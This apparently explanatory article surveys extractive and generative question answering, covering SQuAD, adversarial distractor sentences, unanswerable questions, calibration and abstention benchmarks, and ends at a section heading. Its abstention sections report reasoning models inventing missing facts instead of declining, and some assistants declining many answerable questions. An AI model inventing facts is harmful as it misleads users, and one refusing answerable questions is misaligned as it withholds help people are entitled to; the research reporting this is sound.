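# Extractive and generative question answering, and how far answers from learned knowledge can be trusted

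## Two sources of an answer and two forms it can take

Question answering is the part of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions people ask in ordinary language. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to BASEBALL, a 1961 program that could answer questions such as "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" by looking them up in a structured record of games. For decades afterwards, such systems drew their answers from a database or a collection of documents. Around 2019, researchers found that large language models could answer many questions without either, using only what they had learned in training. Such an answer can look exactly like one taken from a document, but it goes wrong in different ways and is much harder to check.

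### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the possible tokens after "So long and thanks for" include "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get a different answer each time.

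A model answers a question by this same operation. Given the text "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, once that word is added to the text, to "Darwin". The model has no internal table of books and authors in which to look up the answer.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input text into predictions. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters, which include the weights and a smaller set of related numbers. A training program sets the weights by running the model over existing text, comparing each prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifting the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Llama 3.1 went through more than 15 trillion tokens this way. Training makes "Darwin" likely after that question, although nobody enters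 the fact that Darwin wrote the book. "Learned knowledge", which papers often call parametric knowledge, means whatever a model can state from its weights alone.

Training on plain text yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, responses and people's preferences among responses.

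Supplying a passage means putting its text into the input along with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, but every next-token probability now depends on the passage too. A name that would have been very unlikely without the passage can become the most probable continuation because it appears there. This effect ends with the conversation, while the weights affect every answer, with or without a passage.

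### Form and source

An answer's form depends on whether the system selects it from existing text or writes it. Its source is either a text supplied with the question or the model's learned knowledge. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, treats the format of the answer and the evidence behind it as separate dimensions. It gives the example sentence "Einstein was born in 1879." Asked when Einstein was born, an extractive system returns the fifth token of that sentence and a generative system writes "1879", so the user sees the same answer from both.

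Extractive and generative systems produce answers differently. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) describes an extractive system as classifying positions in the passage, marking one as the start of the answer and another as its end. The answer is the unbroken stretch of words from start to end, called a span, so it can't contain any word that is not in the passage. A generative system can choose from its whole vocabulary at each step, which some answers require. In an example from *UnifiedQA* (2020), the passage describes a spring whose water makes drinkers "Grow dotingly enamored of themselves", and the reference answer to the question of what the water does is "fall in love with themselves". The passage contains the meaning of this answer but not its wording, so an extractive system could not produce it.

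People often confuse the form of an answer with its source. Vatsa's web glossary entry *Question Answering* describes extractive systems as finding a span in a passage, and generative systems as writing from facts stored in their parameters, with no document required. Both kinds exist, but the entry leaves out systems that read a passage and write their own answer, as an assistant does when it searches the web first.

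| | Source: a supplied passage (open-book) | Source: learned knowledge alone (closed-book) |
|---|---|---|
| **Form: selected** | Extractive question answering: a span copied from the passage | Empty: without a text there is nothing to select from |
| **Form: written** | Generative question answering with a passage | Generative question answering without a passage |

The empty cell has one borderline case, a multiple-choice test with no passage, where the model selects its answer from the options printed with the question. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein point out that extractive answering is itself a sort of multiple choice in which the options are all the possible spans in the document. Unlike a document, however, a list of options provides no evidence for which answer is right, so the model still has only its learned knowledge to choose between them.

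The line between the columns is also less sharp than a table suggests. Some datasets supply a text that is necessary but insufficient, so the system must add something of its own, and the survey describes the amount of evidence as a continuum. A model that writes its answer when given a passage draws on both sources at once, because its weights take part in every prediction, and the finished sentence doesn't show which words came from which source.

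### One question, three ways to get it wrong

The following passage and the bridge it describes are invented: "Work on the Ostrey Bridge began in 1887. The bridge opened to carts in 1891, and the county added a footpath in 1904." The question is "When did the Ostrey Bridge open?"

An extractive system should return "1891". Its typical mistake is to pick the wrong span, such as "1887", which is also a year near the bridge's name but comes from the wrong sentence. The error is easy to catch because the answer is tied to a specific place in the passage, where anyone can read the surrounding words.

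A generative system with the same passage might write "It opened in 1891, four years after work began." The phrase "four years" is not in the passage, but it follows from the two dates, so the passage supports it. The system might also write "It opened in 1891, when the mayor led the first cart across." This sentence reads well and the year is right, but there is no mayor in the passage, so the second half has no support. This error takes more work to catch than a wrong span, because someone has to break the sentence into separate claims and check each one against the passage. CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation about a passage, is one of several datasets with freely worded answers.

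In the final case, the model has no passage to read, but its training text included a handful of web pages about the bridge. It might write "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1891" or, equally, "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1894." Both sentences have the same form and confident tone, and the user has no text to check them against. In the Stanford lecture *Question Answering*, Hashimoto lists the difficulty of verifying answers among the limits of answering from parameters. The user has to find a source independently, which is work the system was supposed to save.

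### Faithful and factual

An answer is faithful if the supplied passage supports it, and factual if it is true. The sentence about the mayor is unfaithful. It could still be factual, but we can't tell from the passage what happened at the opening.

An answer can be faithful to the passage without being factual, or the reverse. If the passage misprints the bridge's opening year as 1891 when it was really 1892, the answer "1891" is faithful but false. A model whose training text included the county records might answer "1892" despite the passage, which would be factual but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a real-world example in which the input states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model responds with 1998, the correct year. Which answer is better depends on the user's purpose. Someone checking what a contract contains wants its wording, including any errors, while someone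 asking when a company was founded wants the correct year even if the document gives a different one.

Without a passage, an answer can be judged only for factuality, because faithfulness means agreement with the passage. Judging factuality requires some authority outside the passage and the answer, which are all that is needed to judge faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates knowledge of the source from knowledge of the world for clarity, and notes that some earlier work had used the source itself as the "fact", which makes faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing.

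Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is an error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of news articles. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article gave no year. The year was a hallucination under their definition because the article did not support it, but they argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. They also acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

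"Hallucination" has since come to cover false statements of any kind, with or without a document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the reference used to check it. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general-knowledge questions might not. The paper proposes that every test specify in advance a reference world (what counts as true for the task) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). Each claim in an answer can then be labeled true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

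That rule catches fewer errors than it seems to. Nothing in the passage contradicts the claim about the mayor at the Ostrey Bridge, so if the passage is the reference world, the claim is unknown, and the answer passes unless the policy treats everything the passage omits as false. The same sentence is a hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which rule was used to measure it.

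### Declining to answer

To abstain is to decline to answer, or to state that the answer is not known or not in the passage. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, separate the reasons for doing so. One lies in the question and its context. If someone asks who designed the Ostrey Bridge, the passage has no answer, and a system restricted to that passage should abstain however capable it is. An extractive system does this by returning no span, an option that SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark with unanswerable questions mixed in, made part of the task. Another reason lies in the model: the question has a perfectly good answer, but the model is too likely to get it wrong. (Wen and colleagues also count refusals on grounds of human values, such as declining a dangerous request, which have little to do with whether an answer is true.)

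Abstaining comes in degrees, so counting abstentions requires a cutoff. Wen and colleagues classify "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as a partial abstention. Under the grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a response counts as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, but not if it answers directly without sufficient caveats.

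### Confidence and calibration

A model that abstains when it is unsure needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, called its confidence. There are several ways to get this estimate, and they can give different numbers. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes two. The first multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the model writes "1891" as the tokens "18" and "91", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This takes little compute, but the result depends on the wording as well as the fact. "It opened in 1891" makes the same claim in more tokens, and each extra token can only lower the product. The second way is to have the model report a percentage in words. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a third, which is to ask the model the same question 100 times and count how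 often each answer comes back.

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. A system whose figures match is called calibrated. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) applied the term to forecasters. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, 30 percent of them happen in the long run. In question answering, calibration means that, for every value of p, a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct (*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, 2020).

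Suppose a system answers ten questions, each with 70% confidence. If it is calibrated, about seven answers should be right, but the user cannot tell from the confidence figures which ones. The system looks overconfident if only four are right and underconfident if all ten are. Ten answers are too few to be sure, however, because even a perfectly calibrated system would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Real measurements need hundreds of answers or more.

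Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a system is accurate or that its confidence is useful. A system that is right on half its questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. A second system might answer twenty questions, giving ten answers a confidence of 90% and the other ten a confidence of 10%. If nine of the first ten are right and one of the second ten is, this system is just as accurate and just as well calibrated as the first. But if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, the user sees ten answers, nine of them correct, and one correct answer is withheld.

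## Selecting the answer from a passage, or finding none (2016–2018)

An extractive system can return only words from the passage, so a program can easily grade its answers by comparing the returned span with one that a person marked. From 2016, this became one of the most common ways to test reading comprehension in software. For the first two years, every passage in the main test contained an answer, so systems never had to detect that one was missing.

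### How SQuAD was built

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced that test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Earlier reading tests were either small, such as MCTest with 2,640 questions, or partly artificial, with questions a program made by blanking out a word. The Stanford group sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent pages of English Wikipedia and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. The interface prompted them to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph, so that a question would not simply repeat the sentence that answered it.

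The result was 107,785 questions, each answered by a span of text from its paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a paragraph in which precipitation "falls under gravity". About a third of the answers are names of people, places or other entities, another third are ordinary noun phrases, and a fifth are dates and other numbers.

For the questions held back for testing, at least two more workers marked an answer without seeing the first one, which gave graders several acceptable answers to compare against. Although every question was supposed to have an answer in its paragraph, at least one of the extra workers found none for 2.6% of these questions.

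The group's first system for the task, a statistical model using hand-designed clues such as shared words and grammatical structure, found the right sentence 79% of the time but the exact answer only 40% of the time. Most of the difficulty was in finding where the answer starts and stops.

### From scores to a span

Neural networks soon did much better. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described a particularly simple span reader, meaning a model that selects a stretch of the passage as its answer. BERT is a language model, but its training program hides 15% of the tokens in a text and adjusts the network to restore them from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Using both sides helps with span selection, where the words after a candidate answer matter as much as the words before it. A version of BERT that used only the words to the left scored 77.8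 on SQuAD (on the F1 scale explained below), against 87.9 for the same design using both sides.

The model takes the question and passage as one input and turns each token *i* into a list of numbers, *T*ᵢ, that depends on the whole input. Training on SQuAD also produces two lists, *S* and *E*, which are the same for every question. The start score of a token is the dot product *S*·*T*ᵢ (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results), and its end score is *E*·*T*ᵢ. A span from token *i* to token *j* scores *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ. The model returns the highest-scoring span that ends no earlier than it starts.

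Take the sentence "The bridge begun in 1887 opened in 1891" and the question "When did the bridge open?", with these invented scores:

| | The | bridge | begun | in | 1887 | opened | in | 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| **End** | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The highest-scoring start is "1891" and the highest-scoring end is "1887", for a total of 10.5, but the reader rejects that pair because a span can't end before it starts. Among the valid pairs, "1891" on its own scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0, "in 1891" scores 8.5, and "1887" on its own scores 7.5, so the reader returns "1891".

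The probability that token *i* starts the answer is *e* raised to its start score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each token's start score. In the example, that gives "1891" a probability of about 76% and the "in" before it about 17%. Training adjusts the numbers in the network to make the positions the crowdworkers marked more probable. This takes little compute when it starts from an already trained BERT. Devlin and colleagues reached an F1 of 91.0 after about half an hour on a single Google AI accelerator.

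### Exact match and F1

If the second "in" had a start score of 5.2 instead of 3.5, the span "in 1891" would total 10.2 and beat "1891". If the reference answer is "1891", a human reader would accept either span, but they would get different scores.

Exact match removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "1891", the answer "in 1891" gets 0 because "in" is not an article. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. One of the two words in the answer is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. The only word in the reference is in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. When a question has several references, the grader uses the one that gives the highest score. The final figure is the average over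 all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

Wrong answers can also earn partial credit. If the reference were "in 1891", the answer "in 1887" would share one of its two words and earn an F1 of 0.5.

Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by treating one worker's answer as a prediction and the other workers' answers as references. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most mismatches were over where the answer started or ended, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Later papers report human scores of 82.3 and 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1, a slightly revised release. Both sets of scores partly measure how consistently people choose where an answer starts and ends, so a system could exceed them without understanding the passage better than people do.

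### Matching words instead of reading

If every passage contains the answer, a system only has to find the span that fits the question best. For a question that begins with "when", it can look for dates, and if there are two, it can choose the one surrounded by more of the question's words. The system can often find the right answer this way without checking that the passage supports it.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested how far systems relied on such cues by adding a sentence to the end of each passage. One passage states that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, BiDAF, a strong system of the time, correctly returned "John Elway". After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it returned "Jeff Dean", although the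 new sentence is about a different person, number and game.

A program drafted these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and descriptive words in the question with similar or opposite ones, chose a fake answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" led to "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

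Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For four of the systems, Jia and Liang examined the questions that a system had answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. Systems did better when the question shared an exact run of words with the original passage, as one would expect if they worked by matching. In one failure, a system answered "corruption" to the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" when the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

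Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. But the test used the most damaging of up to five added sentences for each question, and over that many attempts someone will probably make a mistake even if the added sentences don't mislead them. With one sentence chosen at random, human F1 fell only to 89.2. The four systems, which had scored between 71 and 80 on the original passages, fell to between 39 and 47.

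Training BiDAF on altered passages raised its F1 on passages with an added sentence from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained system scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake names.

### Questions with no answer

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) attributed this weakness partly to the guarantee that every question has an answer in the passage. To address it, they built SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs to the answerable ones from SQuAD 1.1.

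An unanswerable question is easy to spot if it has nothing to do with the passage, or if it asks for a company and the passage mentions none. Crowdworkers therefore had to write unanswerable questions that referred to things in the passage and highlight a plausible wrong answer of the right type. They also saw the passage's existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

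One paragraph about American conservation law mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the name of a legal measure and appears just after the treaty, so any system that matches types and keywords would accept it as the answer.

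The authors inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

| Type | Share | What the passage states | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other missing information | 24% | Researchers blamed a variant of *Y. pestis* for the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? |
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | A sea-level projection from a third assessment report | The projection in the fourth report |
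| Opposite word | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline? |
| Mutually exclusive claim | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for customers with certain packages | What did it give away unconditionally? |
| Negation | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | What have pharmacies never outsourced? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city for a battle, then came back and held it | After which battle did it leave for good? |
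| Labeling error | 7% | The passage does contain the answer | |

The best system tested had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, even after training on the new questions. Human F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 89.5, based on a majority vote among several workers. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 1, and any other response earns 0. Because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains scores 48.9, which is closer to the best system's score than the human score is.

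Unanswerable questions written by people were harder than those produced automatically. The same system design scored 67.6 on the human-written questions, but 89.6 when the researchers made unanswerable questions by swapping names, numbers and opposites, and 83.0 when they paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article.

The planted answers misled systems as intended. When systems answered an unanswerable question, between 49% and 55% of their answers exactly matched the span that the crowdworker had highlighted as plausible. When people made the same mistake, 46% of their answers matched that span.

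The treaty question also shows that selection guarantees only that the answer's words appear in the passage, in the same order, at a place the user can look up, as "Bald Eagle Protection Act" does. The words may not answer the question, in which case the answer is unfaithful even though the system copied it exactly. The passage may not endorse the words. For example, a reader could select "1889" from "an old guidebook wrongly dates the bridge to 1889". The passage itself may also be false.

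### The no-answer score and its threshold

To abstain, a span reader needs some way to compare its best span with the option of returning nothing. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, ahead of the question and the passage. Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as a span that starts and ends on this marker, and trained the network to give it a high score when the question was unanswerable. At test time the reader returns its best ordinary span only if

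best span score > no-answer score + τ,

where τ (tau) is a threshold. They chose τ by trying values on a separate set of questions and keeping the one that gave the highest F1.

The three questions below are about the passage on the Ostrey Bridge. According to the passage, work began in 1887, the bridge opened to carts in 1891, and the county's footpath dates from 1904. Both the bridge and the scores are invented.

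| Question | Best span | Its score | No-answer score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open to carts? | 1891 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Who designed the bridge? | the county | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| When did the bridge close to carts? | 1891 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

Only the first question has an answer. With τ = 0, the reader answers all three and gets one right. With τ = 2, it abstains on the designer and gets two right. Raising τ to 3 leaves only one right, because the reader now withholds the correct opening date but still gives 1891 as the closing date. With τ = 4, it abstains on everything and again gets two right. No threshold gets all three right, because the question about closing resembles the passage so closely that its wrong answer exceeds the no-answer score by 3.1, while the right answer to the first question exceeds it by only 2.5. SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers in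 effect wrote questions like this one.

The best threshold also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. About a third of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's training set are unanswerable, compared with about half in its test sets. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang suggested that this difference was one reason tuning a threshold worked slightly better than taking the most probable option. A system whose threshold was tuned on a test where half the questions have no answer would probably withhold too many good answers if nearly all its users' questions were answerable.

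### Past the human score

Systems had already passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 when SQuAD 2.0 came out in 2018. By December 10, the leading entry other than BERT, an ensemble that combined the outputs of several models, had also passed the human F1 score, with 91.7 against 91.2. BERT's ensemble reached 93.2. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT's F1 was 83.1, still more than six points below the human score. A top entry from June 2021 on Stanford University's official leaderboard has an F1 of 93.2, against 89.5 for people.

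Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets by the same method as SQuAD's to check whether years of attempts on that test had tuned systems to its particular questions. They found no evidence of this on new Wikipedia passages. But the leaderboard overstated how well systems handled other kinds of text. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on passages from New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people's scores stayed about the same.

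A lower score on unfamiliar text would matter less if a system's confidence also dropped, because the system could then abstain. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT reader on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on answerable questions from five other datasets, including news articles and trivia. Its exact match was 81 on SQuAD and between 18 and 48 on the others. They used the probability of the reader's best span as its confidence. At 60% confidence, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only about 45% of the time on the others, so the same score was too low for familiar text and too high for unfamiliar text. A system can't determine from the score alone which error applies.

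In a sample of confident answers to trivia questions that were marked wrong, 62% were valid alternatives to the reference or started or ended at a slightly different point. Overconfidence on unfamiliar text still mattered in practice. If 80% of its answers had to be right, the reader could answer 48% of questions from an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar ones. A small second model, which predicted whether the reader was right from its top probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer, raised this to 56%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 75%.

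Kamath and colleagues found that training a reader on SQuAD 2.0, which teaches it to abstain, made it no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. When they treated low confidence as a sign that a question was unanswerable, exact match on SQuAD 2.0 was 53 to 54, barely above the 48.9 for giving the same response to every question. A system can be good at judging whether a passage contains an answer but poor at judging whether it will find that answer, or the reverse. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that in five newer language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones also differs from the signal that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

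### Questions from people who want to know

SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers could see the passage and wrote unanswerable questions on purpose. People using a search engine usually ask because they don't know the answer, and their questions are unanswerable for more varied reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) compared SQuAD 2.0 with two datasets of such questions: Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and TyDi QA, which native speakers of eleven languages wrote without seeing the answer. In both of these datasets, at least half of the training questions have no answer in the accompanying Wikipedia article.

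A leading system correctly judged whether a question was answerable 94.1% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 82.5% on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. The articles in the latter two datasets are far longer than SQuAD's single paragraphs, averaging 131 paragraphs in Natural Questions, so answers are easier to miss. The questions are also messier. Some came with an article that lacked the answer, which also happens when systems search for their own documents. Others were too vague to have a single answer or rested on a mistake. For example, "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" has no answer because the studio moved the film planned for that year to 2009.

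Not all of the lower scores show a weakness in the systems, because whether a real question is answerable is often a matter of judgment. On Natural Questions, two human annotators agreed on whether a question was answerable only 78.9% of the time, less often than the system matched the reference labels. On TyDi QA, people agreed 86.9% of the time, so the system had clear room to improve there.

Asai and Choi also trained a model that saw only the question. It judged answerability correctly about 73% of the time on Natural Questions and 70% on TyDi QA, against 63% on SQuAD 2.0, where random guessing would get 50%. When people ask their own questions, the wording often shows that a question is unanswerable, for example because it asks for a top ten list that no single paragraph is likely to contain. The unanswerable questions written by SQuAD's crowdworkers were harder to detect from the wording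 alone, but systems could usually detect them once they could read the short paragraph.

### Unanswerable questions for assistants

Unlike a span reader, a general-purpose assistant writes its answer and has no built-in option for returning nothing. If the passage lacks the answer, the assistant has to write that out, and it can word this in many ways. *AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, therefore uses a second language model to decide whether each response counts as an abstention. Its decisions matched human labels 88% of the time.

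The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and covers six situations in which a model should abstain. SQuAD 2.0 falls under underspecified context, where the supplied text lacks information needed to answer the question. Another example is a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The other five situations involve questions whose answer nobody knows, false premises, subjective questions, answers that may have changed since training, and questions whose intent is unclear.

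The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues, who built the benchmark, focused on recall because the models seldom abstained on answerable questions. Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

The more surprising result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. Two of the reasoning models in the benchmark started out as ordinary assistants that the researchers also tested, which allows a direct comparison:

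| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Accuracy rose by a few points in each pair, while recall fell by 28 points in one and 20 in the other. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. In these subjects, the researchers created unanswerable questions by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level or fell.

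The intermediate steps often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) used a different method and similarly concluded that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain. If so, their errors do not come only from failing to recognize unsolvable problems. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies a comparison inside newer models that is close to BERT's no-answer comparison. It measures how strongly a model leans toward starting an answer or an abstention, with SQuAD 2.0 as one of three tests. The measure reflects whether a question is answerable, but it still favors answering on some unanswerable questions.

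These results don't show that reasoning must damage abstention. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, level with Llama 3.3, and changing the amount of reasoning it did had mixed effects. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question) improved recall in both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. Training can also help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions, and again found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at them.

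*AbstentionBench* tested an earlier generation of models, from 2024 and early 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models from 2026 on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The researchers asked each question twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. A model that detected the difference should have abstained much more often in the second case. Every model did abstain more often, but only by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

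The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was among the options. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models did so on 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra did so on 63%. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, since a model can be unsure about a specialized question even when the correct option is listed. Still, a model's general tendency to abstain affected the outcome much more than whether the question had a correct option.

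## Writing the answer instead of selecting it (2018–2022)

A passage can have the information needed to answer a question without containing the answer as a span. If it names three visitors, the answer to "How many visitors came?" is "three", even if that word never appears. The answer to "Did anyone visit?" is "yes", a word few passages contain. People also ask follow-up questions, such as "Who?", that make sense only in light of the previous question.

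*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) introduced a benchmark with questions of all these kinds. The Conversational Question Answering dataset has 127,000 questions in about 8,000 conversations, each about one passage. The passages come from children's stories, literature, school English exams, news and Wikipedia, with Reddit and science texts kept for testing.

In one passage, it is Jessica's 80th birthday. Her granddaughter Annie is coming over, and so are her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The spans "Jessica" and "80" answer the first two questions, who had a birthday and how old she would be. The third question is whether she planned to have any visitors, and the answer is "Yes". The last two are "How many?", answered by "Three", and "Who?", answered by "Annie, Melanie and Josh". The three names are in the passage, but no single span lists them this way.

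To measure how much such questions depend on the conversation, the researchers gave people 300 questions of one or two words. People scored an F1 of 86.4 when they saw the whole conversation so far, 79.8 when they saw only the previous question and answer, and 19.9 when they saw none of it.

### How CoQA's answers came about

Two crowdworkers held each conversation, one asking and one answering, and both could see the passage. The answerer first highlighted a stretch of the passage that supported the answer, called the rationale. The interface copied it into the answer box, and the answerer edited it into a natural reply. The rationale for "Three" is the two sentences that name the visitors, so a reader can check the count even though the word "three" isn't there. Systems don't receive the rationales at test time.

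In CoQA, 33.2% of answers do not match any span in the passage, even when punctuation and capital letters are ignored. In 100 conversations the researchers examined, nearly 79% of these answers were "yes" or "no", and another 14% were spans reworded to sound natural, usually by adding or removing one word. Counts made up 5%, and the remaining 2% were choices between options in the question, as in "Is Jenny older or younger?"

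QuAC, another conversational dataset from 2018, used only spans as answers. Its questioners saw only the title of a Wikipedia article, so they asked about text they hadn't read. The answers average 15.1 words, compared with 2.7 in CoQA.

### How a generative reader computes an answer

*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* describes a common design for a generative reader, with two parts. The encoder turns the question and passage into lists of numbers, one for each token, much as BERT does. The decoder uses these lists and the tokens written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is the product of the steps:

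P(answer | question, passage) = P(*a*₁ | question, passage) × P(*a*₂ | *a*₁, question, passage) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁, question, passage)

Training adjusts the weights to raise this product for the reference answers. To answer a new question, the software usually picks the most probable token at each step.

The passage influences every step of this calculation, but a generative reader, unlike a span reader, gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, including tokens that are not in the passage. Training can make words from the passage more likely, but a strong association in the weights can outweigh that tendency.

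Some generators strengthen the tendency with a copying mechanism. At each step, the network computes a second set of probabilities, spread over the words of the passage, and a number *g* between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight each set gets:

P(word) = *g* × P(word from the vocabulary) + (1 − *g*) × P(word copied from the passage)

Suppose the passage says that the invented Ostrey Bridge opened in 1891, and the decoder has written "It opened in". The vocabulary probabilities are 2% for "1891" and 5% for "1894", and the copying probability of "1891" is 80%. With *g* = 0.3, "1891" gets 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.8, or about 57%. "1894" is not in the passage, so it gets only 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. But the network also sets *g*. At *g* = 0.98, "1894" would get 4.9% and "1891" only 3.6%, so the decoder would write the wrong year even though it could copy the right one.

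### Selecting against writing on CoQA

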